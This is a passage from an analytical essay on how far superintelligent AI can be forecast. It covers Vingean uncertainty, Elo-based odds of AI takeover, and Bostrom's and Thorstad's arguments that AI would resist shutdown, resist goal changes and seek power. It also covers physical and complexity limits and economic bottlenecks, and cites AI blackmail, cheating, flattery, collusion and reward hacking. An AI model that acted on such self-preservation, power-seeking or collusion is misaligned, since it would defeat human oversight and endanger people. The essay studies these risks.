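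An observer can make identical forecasts of two chess programs' moves but different forecasts of their games. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and the observer, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. A second program picks its moves by rolling a twenty-sided die. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the second one will soon lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, whereas one from the die is probably a blunder. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will get.

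The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to prove the negative half of the claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

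The proof concerns only predictions that are both precise and consistent. A forecaster who predicted each move correctly nine times out of ten would get every move of a forty-move game right only 1.5% of the time. That forecaster would fail Yampolskiy's test despite knowing a great deal about how the system plays. Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random prediction is possible.

The second step also fails in simple domains. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so they can draw against a perfect machine and predict its moves, however intelligent it is at other things. The proof therefore shows at most that nobody can match a superintelligence on every decision, not that any particular decision is unpredictable.

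Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a given behaviour. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs. Yampolskiy then cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld that favours Yudkowsky's side. They found physical processes whose exact course can be computed only by running every step, but whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules.

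Yampolskiy concludes from the unpredictability of AI that completely safe AI is impossible, but safety does not require foreseeing every action. It would be enough to guarantee that certain results never occur, though nobody knows how to do that for a superintelligence.

### How large the lead must be

A forecaster can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win only if they know the program's goal and how well it plays, and its opponent is weaker. The Elo formula shows how much the gap in skill matters. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.50, so knowing that both are brilliant doesn't help predict the winner.

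Deep Blue was a poor example of a predictable winner. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, the expected score for a player with a lead of 120 Elo points. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, which corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points. Its programmers knew it would play to win, but they had no good reason to be sure it would succeed. Forecasting a win is safe for today's programs, which are more than 700 points above the best human.

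That safety comes from a long record of games. Nobody has comparable ratings for persuasion, weapons design or taking over a government, and skill in one domain may not carry over to another. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. The same entry, on the website Arbital, warns that an AI that searches for strategies in unfamiliar places may surprise people and still be less competent than they are.

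How much intelligence helps also depends on the domain. Greater intelligence gives no advantage at tic-tac-toe when both players know the game. In a richer domain, the stronger side may have options that the weaker side would not recognise even if it saw them. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not realise that it could cool a house, because they would not know the physics it relies on.

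Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would be as one-sided as a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of their book, agrees and compares humanity to small children who plan to trap a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream. The children will fail because they don't know what it would take to trap an adult. When the gap in ability is that wide, a forecaster can predict the winner without a rating.

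The gap between AI systems and humans may be narrower at first. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or cheaper AI models that monitored its messages, could stop a moderately superhuman system. The comparison with cavalry is convincing for a system far beyond human level, but it is weak evidence about the first system to get slightly past that level.

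### Rivals of similar strength

A natural extension of the Elo formula to more than two contestants gives each one a chance of winning proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is its rating. The table assumes that exactly one contestant wins, that all the leader's rivals have the same rating, and that no contestants cooperate.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of winning against 1 rival | Against 10 rivals | Against 100 rivals |
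|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 400 points | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 800 points | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A system that would beat any single rival 91% of the time has only an even chance against ten of them. Forecasting the winner therefore requires knowing how many strong systems will exist as well as how strong the best one is.

The leader's chances also depend on whether each competitor plays for itself. They may fall if the ten rivals join forces and rise if the rivals exhaust one another. Kraus suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that they might stop it from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents might instead collude and leave people out. The outcome depends on which alliances form, so it can't be predicted from ratings.

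*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even a very capable forecaster would fail to model the rivals' reactions. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, and no past data can show how others will behave once a new system is operating among them at scale. If they expect the system to predict their behaviour, they may change it in response. The number of joint choices also grows quickly, reaching ten billion for ten agents with ten options each.

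This is a strong argument against forecasting the details, but some broad features of a competition may remain predictable. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to behave in some of the ways that economic rationality would suggest. The Elo calculation also supports one broad forecast. If a person competed against ten systems that were each 800 points stronger, the person's chance of winning would be 0.1%. One of the systems would almost certainly win, though we could not say which. Outside chess, the harm to people would depend on the winning system's goals.

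### Bostrom's three grounds

Chess programmers write the goal into the program. For a more general system, a forecaster needs some other way to learn what it will aim at. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so knowing that a system is brilliant does not tell us what it wants. He nevertheless offers three grounds for prediction:

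- **Design:** if the developers can reliably give the system a chosen goal, it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance:** if they build it by copying a human brain in detail, it may keep that person's motives.
- **Convergent instrumental reasons:** some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so the system will probably pursue them whatever its final goal is.

Predicting a system's behavior from its design is only as reliable as its developers' methods. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers now grow AI systems instead of crafting them. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction and produced a taste for ice cream that no observer would have foreseen.

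Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they note that evolution acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while AI training adjusts every parameter directly. They think training is more like an upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that the same reasoning fails for extramarital sex. The two examples are compatible, since an upbringing may predict the values people profess better than what they do when tempted.

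Watching a system behave well may not reveal its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two models of an AI that both match everything an observer has seen but favour opposite actions after one change to the environment. More observations of the original environment would not distinguish them. The result applies to observers who see only behaviour, so methods that examine a system's internal workings might do better.

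Bostrom wrote about inheritance with whole-brain emulation in mind, and he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt the original motives. The idea may also apply more loosely to language models, because they learn from human writing. Barnett and colleagues argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares describe as alien, such as a chatbot's antisemitism, is distinctly human. S.K. answers that human drives have also led to genocide. A system that inherits traits from humanity in general could have a much wider range of goals than one that inherits them from a single known person.

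Convergent subgoals are useful for forecasting because forecasters can predict them without knowing a system's final goal. A system can usually do less for its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop people from changing the goal, since a future version with other aims would do less for the current goal. Bostrom adds power-related subgoals, such as acquiring resources, and thinks this way of predicting behavior works better for more intelligent agents because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

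He also lists exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any one copy. Both exceptions depend on the agent's situation, so this kind of forecast also depends partly on circumstances.

### From useful to pursued

The main objection is that a subgoal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it very far. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

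- **Goal Realization:** power would help agents with many different goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many would seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad could use more money for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Likewise, an AI might find power useful without thinking it worth the destruction of humanity. The usual arguments for catastrophe depend on the AI thinking it is worth that, which does not follow from the usefulness of power alone.

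The argument lacks evidence that AI systems will care too little about people. Training has produced wrong goals. One agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests. Thorstad thinks these simple systems are a poor guide to models that understand instructions and morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

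That test is weak evidence because developers train chatbots to give acceptable answers. A refusal does not show what the same model would do as an agent with a long task and little supervision. But Thorstad's logical point does not depend on the test. A forecaster who knows only that power is useful cannot predict how much power an AI will seek or what the AI will give up to get it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The model represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. Under these assumptions, power is a convergent goal in several senses, but not every pair of options can be ranked by how much power each gives.

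For example, suppose an agent must choose between two paths that lead to different subsets of four possible outcomes.

| Outcomes open on path 1 | Outcomes open on path 2 | Chance that a random goal favours path 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 50% |
| A, B, C | D | 75% |
| A, B, C, D | D | 100%, counting ties |

In the first row, we can't predict anything from the idea that agents seek power. In the last row, path 1 offers everything that path 2 does and more, so the agent has no reason to prefer path 2, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power resembles the last row, which is why Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power.

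An agent has that chance only if its lead is very large. An agent among many equals must bargain, and its best choice depends on what the others want and how they will respond. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most when a single system is far ahead of everyone else, which is also where the Elo argument works best. Even then, the prediction depends on the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Training does not pick goals that way, and a goal that gives weight to people's freedom could make total control the worst option.

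### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares use a broader version of the same idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", separates what they think anyone can predict from what almost nobody can. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without calculating where each molecule will go, and that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn.

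The book makes a small number of easy calls about AI. Someone in 1975 could have predicted that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and someone in 2006 that a superintelligence could predict how some proteins fold. The book also classes humanity's defeat and extinction as easy calls, but treats the date of superintelligence and its method of attack as hard ones. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* says that the easy calls cover a narrow range of topics and do not justify other predictions. Yudkowsky's older post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, says that outcomes which seem "forced" should be rare.

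We know how a lottery works, so we can easily predict that a ticket will lose. If the lottery draws six numbers from 49, there are about 14 million combinations, all equally likely. The argument for extinction is also based on counting possibilities. Its premise is that most goals a superintelligence could have would leave no room for people. But nobody knows how likely training is to produce each of those goals, so the count does not give a probability of extinction.

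Most of the critics, including Quirk and The Argument, accept that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. But neither Quirk nor The Argument is convinced that it would almost certainly want something that destroys us. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports wide agreement among safety advocates that a superintelligence would be inclined towards world domination, though they disagree more about extinction. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

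People who understand AI disagree about Yudkowsky's prediction more than people who understand ice disagree about whether it melts. This does not prove him wrong, but it is a reason to doubt that the prediction is easy. Kraus divides the prediction into three claims: developers will fail to give AI the right goals, a hostile AI would succeed, and nothing that happens beforehand will prevent it. If each claim has a 90% probability and the three are independent, the probability that all are true is 73%. For that to reach 99.5%, each claim would need a probability of about 99.8%.

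On the last question, Kraus objects to the book's story, in which developers finish training a superhuman AI called Sable but do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus considers this unrealistic today and even less likely in a world with AI as capable as Sable. Outside evaluators such as METR already examine some frontier models before release, and California and New York have laws covering frontier developers. These measures may be far too weak to stop a superintelligence, but they are evidence against a story in which society hardly reacts.

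Barnett and colleagues make a more basic complaint, that the theory behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts nothing about earlier systems and so cannot be tested before it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares cite present-day cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models, but both sides say these cases support their view. A forecast that predicts a final result but not the steps leading to it is hard to check before the result arrives.

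A forecaster who cannot establish what a superintelligence will want has no better grounds for confidence in safety than in extinction. Quirk was persuaded by the book's more modest claim that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine".

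## Limits that hold at any level of intelligence

Some forecasts about a superintelligence don't depend on its goals. Mars never comes closer to Earth than about 55 million kilometres, so light takes at least about six minutes to get there and back. However intelligent a system on Earth becomes, it can't see the result of a command to a Martian rover any sooner. This delay sets an upper bound on how fast any system on Earth can get feedback from the rover. A lower bound, by contrast, is a level of performance that at least one possible system could reach.

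A forecast based on a bound doesn't require estimating a trend or assuming that it will continue. It also holds however AI research, investment and politics affect one another, provided the bound is true. The delay will still be six minutes. But few bounds are this relevant to the questions people ask about AI, and experts have relied on some that nobody had proved.

### Energy and experiments

Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits on any intelligent system. One is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A current AI chip uses roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation. If each operation has to erase a thousand bits, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and chips could still become about 300,000 times more efficient. At an improvement of 1.5 times a year, that would take 31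 years, so the limit has almost no bearing on a ten-year forecast. Designs that erase fewer bits could become even more efficient.

The pace of experiments matters much sooner. Economists use the term "marginal returns to labour" for what one more worker adds. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He names five limiting factors and suggests that intelligence could get round some of them in the long run.

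| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Laboratory methods that replace live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | A better trial system |
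| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Only the last row is absolute. The first sets a firm limit as long as the experimental method stays the same. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for results. If an AI thinks k times faster, the project takes

T = 6 + 4/k

years. A hundredfold speed-up shortens it to 6.04 years, and no further increase in speed can bring it below six. To do better, the AI must find a plan that needs fewer or shorter experiments. Nobody can calculate how far that would go, because it depends on methods that nobody has invented.

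Amodei still expects biology to speed up a great deal. The time experiments take limits how soon one chain of them can finish, but many chains can run side by side. If a discovery requires five experiments in sequence and each lasts two months, it will take at least ten months. With enough laboratories, though, a hundred independent discoveries could be made in the same ten months. Amodei thinks that many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent in this way, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at ten or more times the present rate.

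His evidence is suggestive. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, though it could also be because their laboratories are better funded. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. They spent some of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR does, so a lack of ingenuity explains only part of the delay.

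### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by e₀ and errors double every T days, the error after t days is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If an initial error e₀ doubles every T days, it reaches E, the level at which the forecast stops being useful, after T × log₂(E/e₀) days. Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the forecast very little. The table shows this for a weather forecast whose errors double every two days. Its last column assumes that forecasters gain precision by averaging independent measurements, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many measurements.

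| Improvement in precision | Extra days of useful forecast | Increase in measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 1 million times |
| 1 million times | 40 | 1 trillion times |

Each extra day of forecast doubles the number of measurements needed. Errors in the smallest eddies of the real atmosphere grow faster than this, so these figures are optimistic. More intelligence could improve the instruments and the model, but the length of the forecast would still grow only with the logarithm of the number of measurements. Amodei therefore expects even an extremely powerful AI to see only slightly further ahead than people can in a chaotic system.

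How much this matters depends on the doubling time. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them take a few million years to double, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by tens of millions of years. Nobody has measured a doubling time for politics or markets, so calling them chaotic doesn't help a forecaster estimate how far ahead they can be predicted.

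Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. In 1985 NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft reached a comet using little more than leftover fuel. Its controllers took advantage of the fact that a small push at the right moment can greatly change a path between several large bodies. An AI that could not predict a chaotic system far ahead might still steer it with frequent small corrections.

Prediction has limits, but people may not be close to them, so intelligence far above the human level could still bring substantial benefits. Some writers conclude from the limits that it would bring little benefit. Kaj Sotala disagrees in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that the limits are real and probably apply to human societies as well as the weather, but thinks AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and might do so quickly.

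Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while psychiatrists, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. Shanteau's explanation is that the first group repeatedly faces similar tasks and soon learns whether it was right. An AI that could study millions of recorded cases might overcome a lack of feedback. But stockbrokers may do badly because share prices are close to unpredictable for anyone, in which case practice would not help. The comparison doesn't show whether poor feedback or unpredictability explains the bad performance, so the room for improvement remains unknown.

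### Hard problems with good approximations

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Its limits apply to every computer program, including a superintelligence. Perfect chess, for example, would require searching a tree of possible games far too large for any computer. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess. The conclusion is correct but almost useless as a forecast, because today's programs already beat every human player without playing perfectly.

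A forecaster needs a different kind of theorem, one showing that even a good approximation is out of reach. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists know much less about the limits of approximation. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

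One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. No fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. But this limit applies to what an algorithm can guarantee for every network, including the worst case. A program might still regularly reach 99% on the networks that engineers have in practice.

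Theory may not even be able to predict how well an approximation will work. Genewein and colleagues give the example of compressing a file by discarding some detail. No general method can calculate in advance how much accuracy a summary of a given length can keep. The only way to find out is to run all the candidate programs, starting with the shortest. Genewein and colleagues suspect that many practical problems are similar, and recommend relying first on measurements such as scaling laws, which forecasters would still have to extrapolate.

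### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many limits in complexity theory depend on conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all of them takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH said that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least

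2^(cn)

steps. A stronger version, SETH, said that as the conditions get longer, no method does much better than trying everything. Theorists used the two hypotheses to derive limits for many other problems. For example, if ETH is true, then the obvious way of finding k people in a network who all know one another is essentially the best.

Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, acknowledged in its 2016 post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). But he thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them in the near future, a forecast that held for ten years.

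On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, which apart from smaller factors is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

For any c above zero, the exponent is eventually smaller than cn, so ETH is false, and therefore so is SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of another such algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month. The limits theorists derived from ETH may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but the old arguments no longer support them.

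The refutation matters as little for practical forecasts as the hypothesis did. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the new exponent for a puzzle with a million variables is 0.97n, barely less than n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles.

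People believed the exponential time hypothesis mainly because capable researchers had looked for a faster algorithm for decades and failed. Their failure is good evidence that people can't find one, but much weaker evidence that a better researcher couldn't. A forecaster who uses such a conjecture to predict what a superintelligence can't do is assuming that the superintelligence won't refute it. The prediction that no AI will break today's encryption has the same weakness, because most encryption depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

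Experts can also expect a limit to be less strict than it is, as most did for multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes roughly n^ω steps for large n, and many theorists were extremely confident that ω was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof in November that ω is exactly 9/4. For tables with a million rows, n^(9/4) is about 32 times n².

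Such conjectures still have value. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow objects that people who cite past surprises ignore the vast majority of theorems that turned out as expected. The Unique Games Conjecture has held up better than ETH. A sensible forecaster would give each conjecture a probability, though experts may disagree on it. Fortnow reports that the theorist Ryan Williams put the chance that P = NP at 20%, while Fortnow put it close to zero. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the question was still open on 3 December, and Fortnow did not expect AI to settle it soon.

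### AIXI, the theoretical ceiling

Genewein and colleagues also describe a proved upper bound on intelligence itself. It starts from a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed for an agent π:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It weights every computable explanation of its observations by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

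The theory also implies a limit on how much an agent can learn from a given amount of data. Suppose a million explanations are equally likely, and each observation answers one yes-or-no question. Each observation can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so even a perfect learner typically needs about twenty observations to find the right one. After only ten, a superintelligence would still have around a thousand explanations left. This example makes Amodei's point about particle physicists precise.

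We can infer little about real systems from AIXI. No computer can run it, and the simplest approximations need enormous increases in computation for small gains. No one can calculate the score either, so we don't know how far below the ceiling a person or a current model is. The ceiling applies only to the average over all environments. On a particular set of tasks, a specialised system may do better than AIXI, so the ceiling doesn't limit performance on the tasks people care about.

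Genewein and colleagues use the theory mainly to argue that intelligence forms a continuum with no natural stopping point at the human level. The argument is sound, but room for a higher average score does not guarantee room for improvement at any given task. For example, no system can improve on the best human play in tic-tac-toe, because people can already play it perfectly.

### Exploratory engineering

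One workable design is enough to prove that something is possible, but proving it impossible requires ruling out every design. The engineer Eric Drexler built a method on this difference and called it exploratory engineering. The analyst designs a machine that nobody can yet build, using only well-understood physics and leaving generous safety margins wherever the details are uncertain. If the design would work, it sets a lower bound on what future technology can do, since later engineers may find something better.

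Spaceflight is a good historical example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket must gain about 9.4 kilometres a second of speed, including what it loses to air resistance and gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore be about 8.5 times as heavy fully fuelled as empty, which is difficult but possible. Decades before a rocket reached orbit, anyone who accepted this calculation could know that it was possible.

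The calculation didn't show when such a rocket would be built, who would build it, or what design they would use. The rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. It was a Soviet missile, funded because of a military rivalry unrelated to the equation.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to machines built atom by atom, and designed a mechanical computer that would perform 10^16 instructions a second on one watt. Such a lower bound is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could not place atoms with the control that Drexler's broader programme required, and nobody has yet built the computer. Erdil avoids this problem by using the human brain as proof that human-level intelligence is possible, since brains already exist.

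### What bounds add to a forecast

An upper and a lower bound together can narrow a long-range forecast considerably. Operations and instructions are slightly different units, so only the rough size of these figures matters.

| | Operations or instructions per joule |
|---|---|
| Current AI chips | about 10^12 |
| Drexler's design | 10^16 |
| Landauer limit, erasing 1,000 bits per operation | about 3 × 10^17 |

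If Drexler's analysis is right, the best achievable efficiency is at least ten thousand times today's. The Landauer limit allows only about another thirtyfold improvement beyond that, unless designers find ways to erase fewer bits. Physics gives an estimate of the ceiling, which early data on an S-curve can't provide, but forecasters must still take the timing from a trend. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, chips will match Drexler's design in 23 years, but neither bound depends on that growth continuing.

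Bounds can also rule out some forecasts about AI. If errors in weather forecasts double every two days and forecasts are now good for ten days, predicting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would take measurements about 10^53 times more precise than today's. We can dismiss any scenario that depends on an AI making such a prediction, without knowing anything else about the AI. Genewein and colleagues admit that most questions are harder. The known limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

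A limit also doesn't give the probability of any outcome it allows. Tsiolkovsky's equation allowed a satellite in 1910 as much as in 1957, and a forecaster would have learned more about which decade to expect one from military budgets.

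## Why effects on the economy and society are harder to forecast

OpenAI can test its models before anyone else, so it should be able to forecast their abilities at least as well as any outsider. It did worse at forecasting what customers would pay for them. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The figure had hardly changed in two months, and customers had shown little enthusiasm for the latest model, GPT-6.2. If a developer can misjudge the effect of its own product over a few months, forecasts of AI's effect on whole economies over ten years need wide margins, even if they get the technology right.

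### The slow part of the job

Suppose AI makes 90% of a job a hundred times faster and leaves the other 10% as it was. Work that took 100 hours now takes 10.9, so the whole job is only about nine times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes k times faster,

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
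|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Capability trends mostly help a forecaster estimate k, the gain on the part of a job that AI does. If AI does 90% of the job, mistaking a hundredfold gain for a thousandfold one changes the estimated gain on the whole job by only 8%. With a hundredfold gain, mistaking a share of 90% for 95% changes that estimate by 83%. The overall gain depends mainly on how much of the job AI can't do, which no capability index measures.

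The share also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues expect growing pressure to automate the tasks that still need people, because those tasks delay the rest. Regulators can limit this automation by requiring a person to approve each decision.

Some bottlenecks are rules that set minimum waiting times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US drug regulator's 2020 meeting on the Pfizer vaccine, held almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason for the delay is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster research would not have shortened that notice period.

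Even an accurate estimate of how much AI will speed up work isn't enough to predict its effect on employment. Suppose a firm's work becomes nine times faster and its prices fall to a ninth. If customers then buy three times as much, the firm needs a third as many workers, but if they buy 27 times as much, it needs three times as many. Economic models of automation therefore have to estimate how much more customers will buy when prices fall, which can't be derived from a forecast of AI's abilities.

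### How the public reacts

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some forecasters extended infection curves and expected countries without lockdowns to do far worse than countries with them. They overlooked that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay home without being ordered to.

A hypothetical example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose two countries start with the same number of infections, and only one locks down. Each infected person infects 2.5 others if people behave as normal, and 0.75 under lockdown. After ten rounds of infection, new cases have grown about 9,500-fold in the country without a lockdown and fallen to 6% of their starting level in the other, a difference of about 170,000-fold. If people in the country without a lockdown instead cut their own contacts by 60%, each case leads to one more, new cases stay level, and the difference is only about 18-fold.

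This mistake distorts estimates of a policy's economic damage as well as its benefits. Lockdowns saved fewer lives than the extended curves implied, but they also did less economic damage than those curves would suggest, because many people would have avoided restaurants anyway.

Forecasters could have predicted that people would cut their contacts, since it is implausible that everyone would keep eating out as usual while hospitals overflowed. How much people would cut them was harder to predict. If they had cut their contacts by 40% instead of 60%, new cases would have grown 58-fold over the same ten rounds.

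Some people who followed AI closely made a similar mistake. They expected AI to keep improving but did not expect a product like ChatGPT to make its risks a subject of ordinary politics. Early discussions of AI safety also dealt at length with whether a superhuman system could escape from an isolated computer, but companies later connected their models to the internet because it was profitable. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy foresaw this commercial pressure in 2015, so the development could be predicted, but doing so required thinking about what companies would want as well as what the systems could do.

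### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People also react to forecasts. Suppose data-centre companies will invest $200 billion whatever anyone predicts, and add 80 cents for every dollar of investment that a trusted forecaster predicts, because none of them wants to run short of capacity. A forecast of f billion dollars then produces investment of

y = 200 + 0.8f

The only forecast that comes true is $1,000 billion. If bad news cuts the fixed part by $20 billion, from $200 billion to $180 billion, the forecast that comes true drops by $100 billion, to $900 billion. A change in the fixed part is multiplied by 1/(1 − b), where b is the strength of the reaction. This multiplier is 5 in the example, where b = 0.8, and 20 at b = 0.95, so the stronger the reaction, the more precisely a forecaster needs to know it.

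Warnings can have the opposite effect. If a prediction of danger makes people take precautions, b is negative and their reaction offsets part of any shock. At b = −0.5, the $20 billion loss would shrink to about $13 billion, and a warning that helped reduce the damage may later look like a bad forecast.

*FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for large-scale computer models of society, argues that modellers with suitable data could work out in advance whether a prediction will fulfil itself, defeat itself or have no effect. That may be possible for routine forecasts, such as traffic reports, to which people respond every day. There is far less data on how people respond to predictions of superintelligence. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 147 points in one episode in September 2026. That was well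 under 1%, and the index often moves as much without any such warning, so the fall tells us little about how strongly people respond to these predictions.

### Early accidents and early laws

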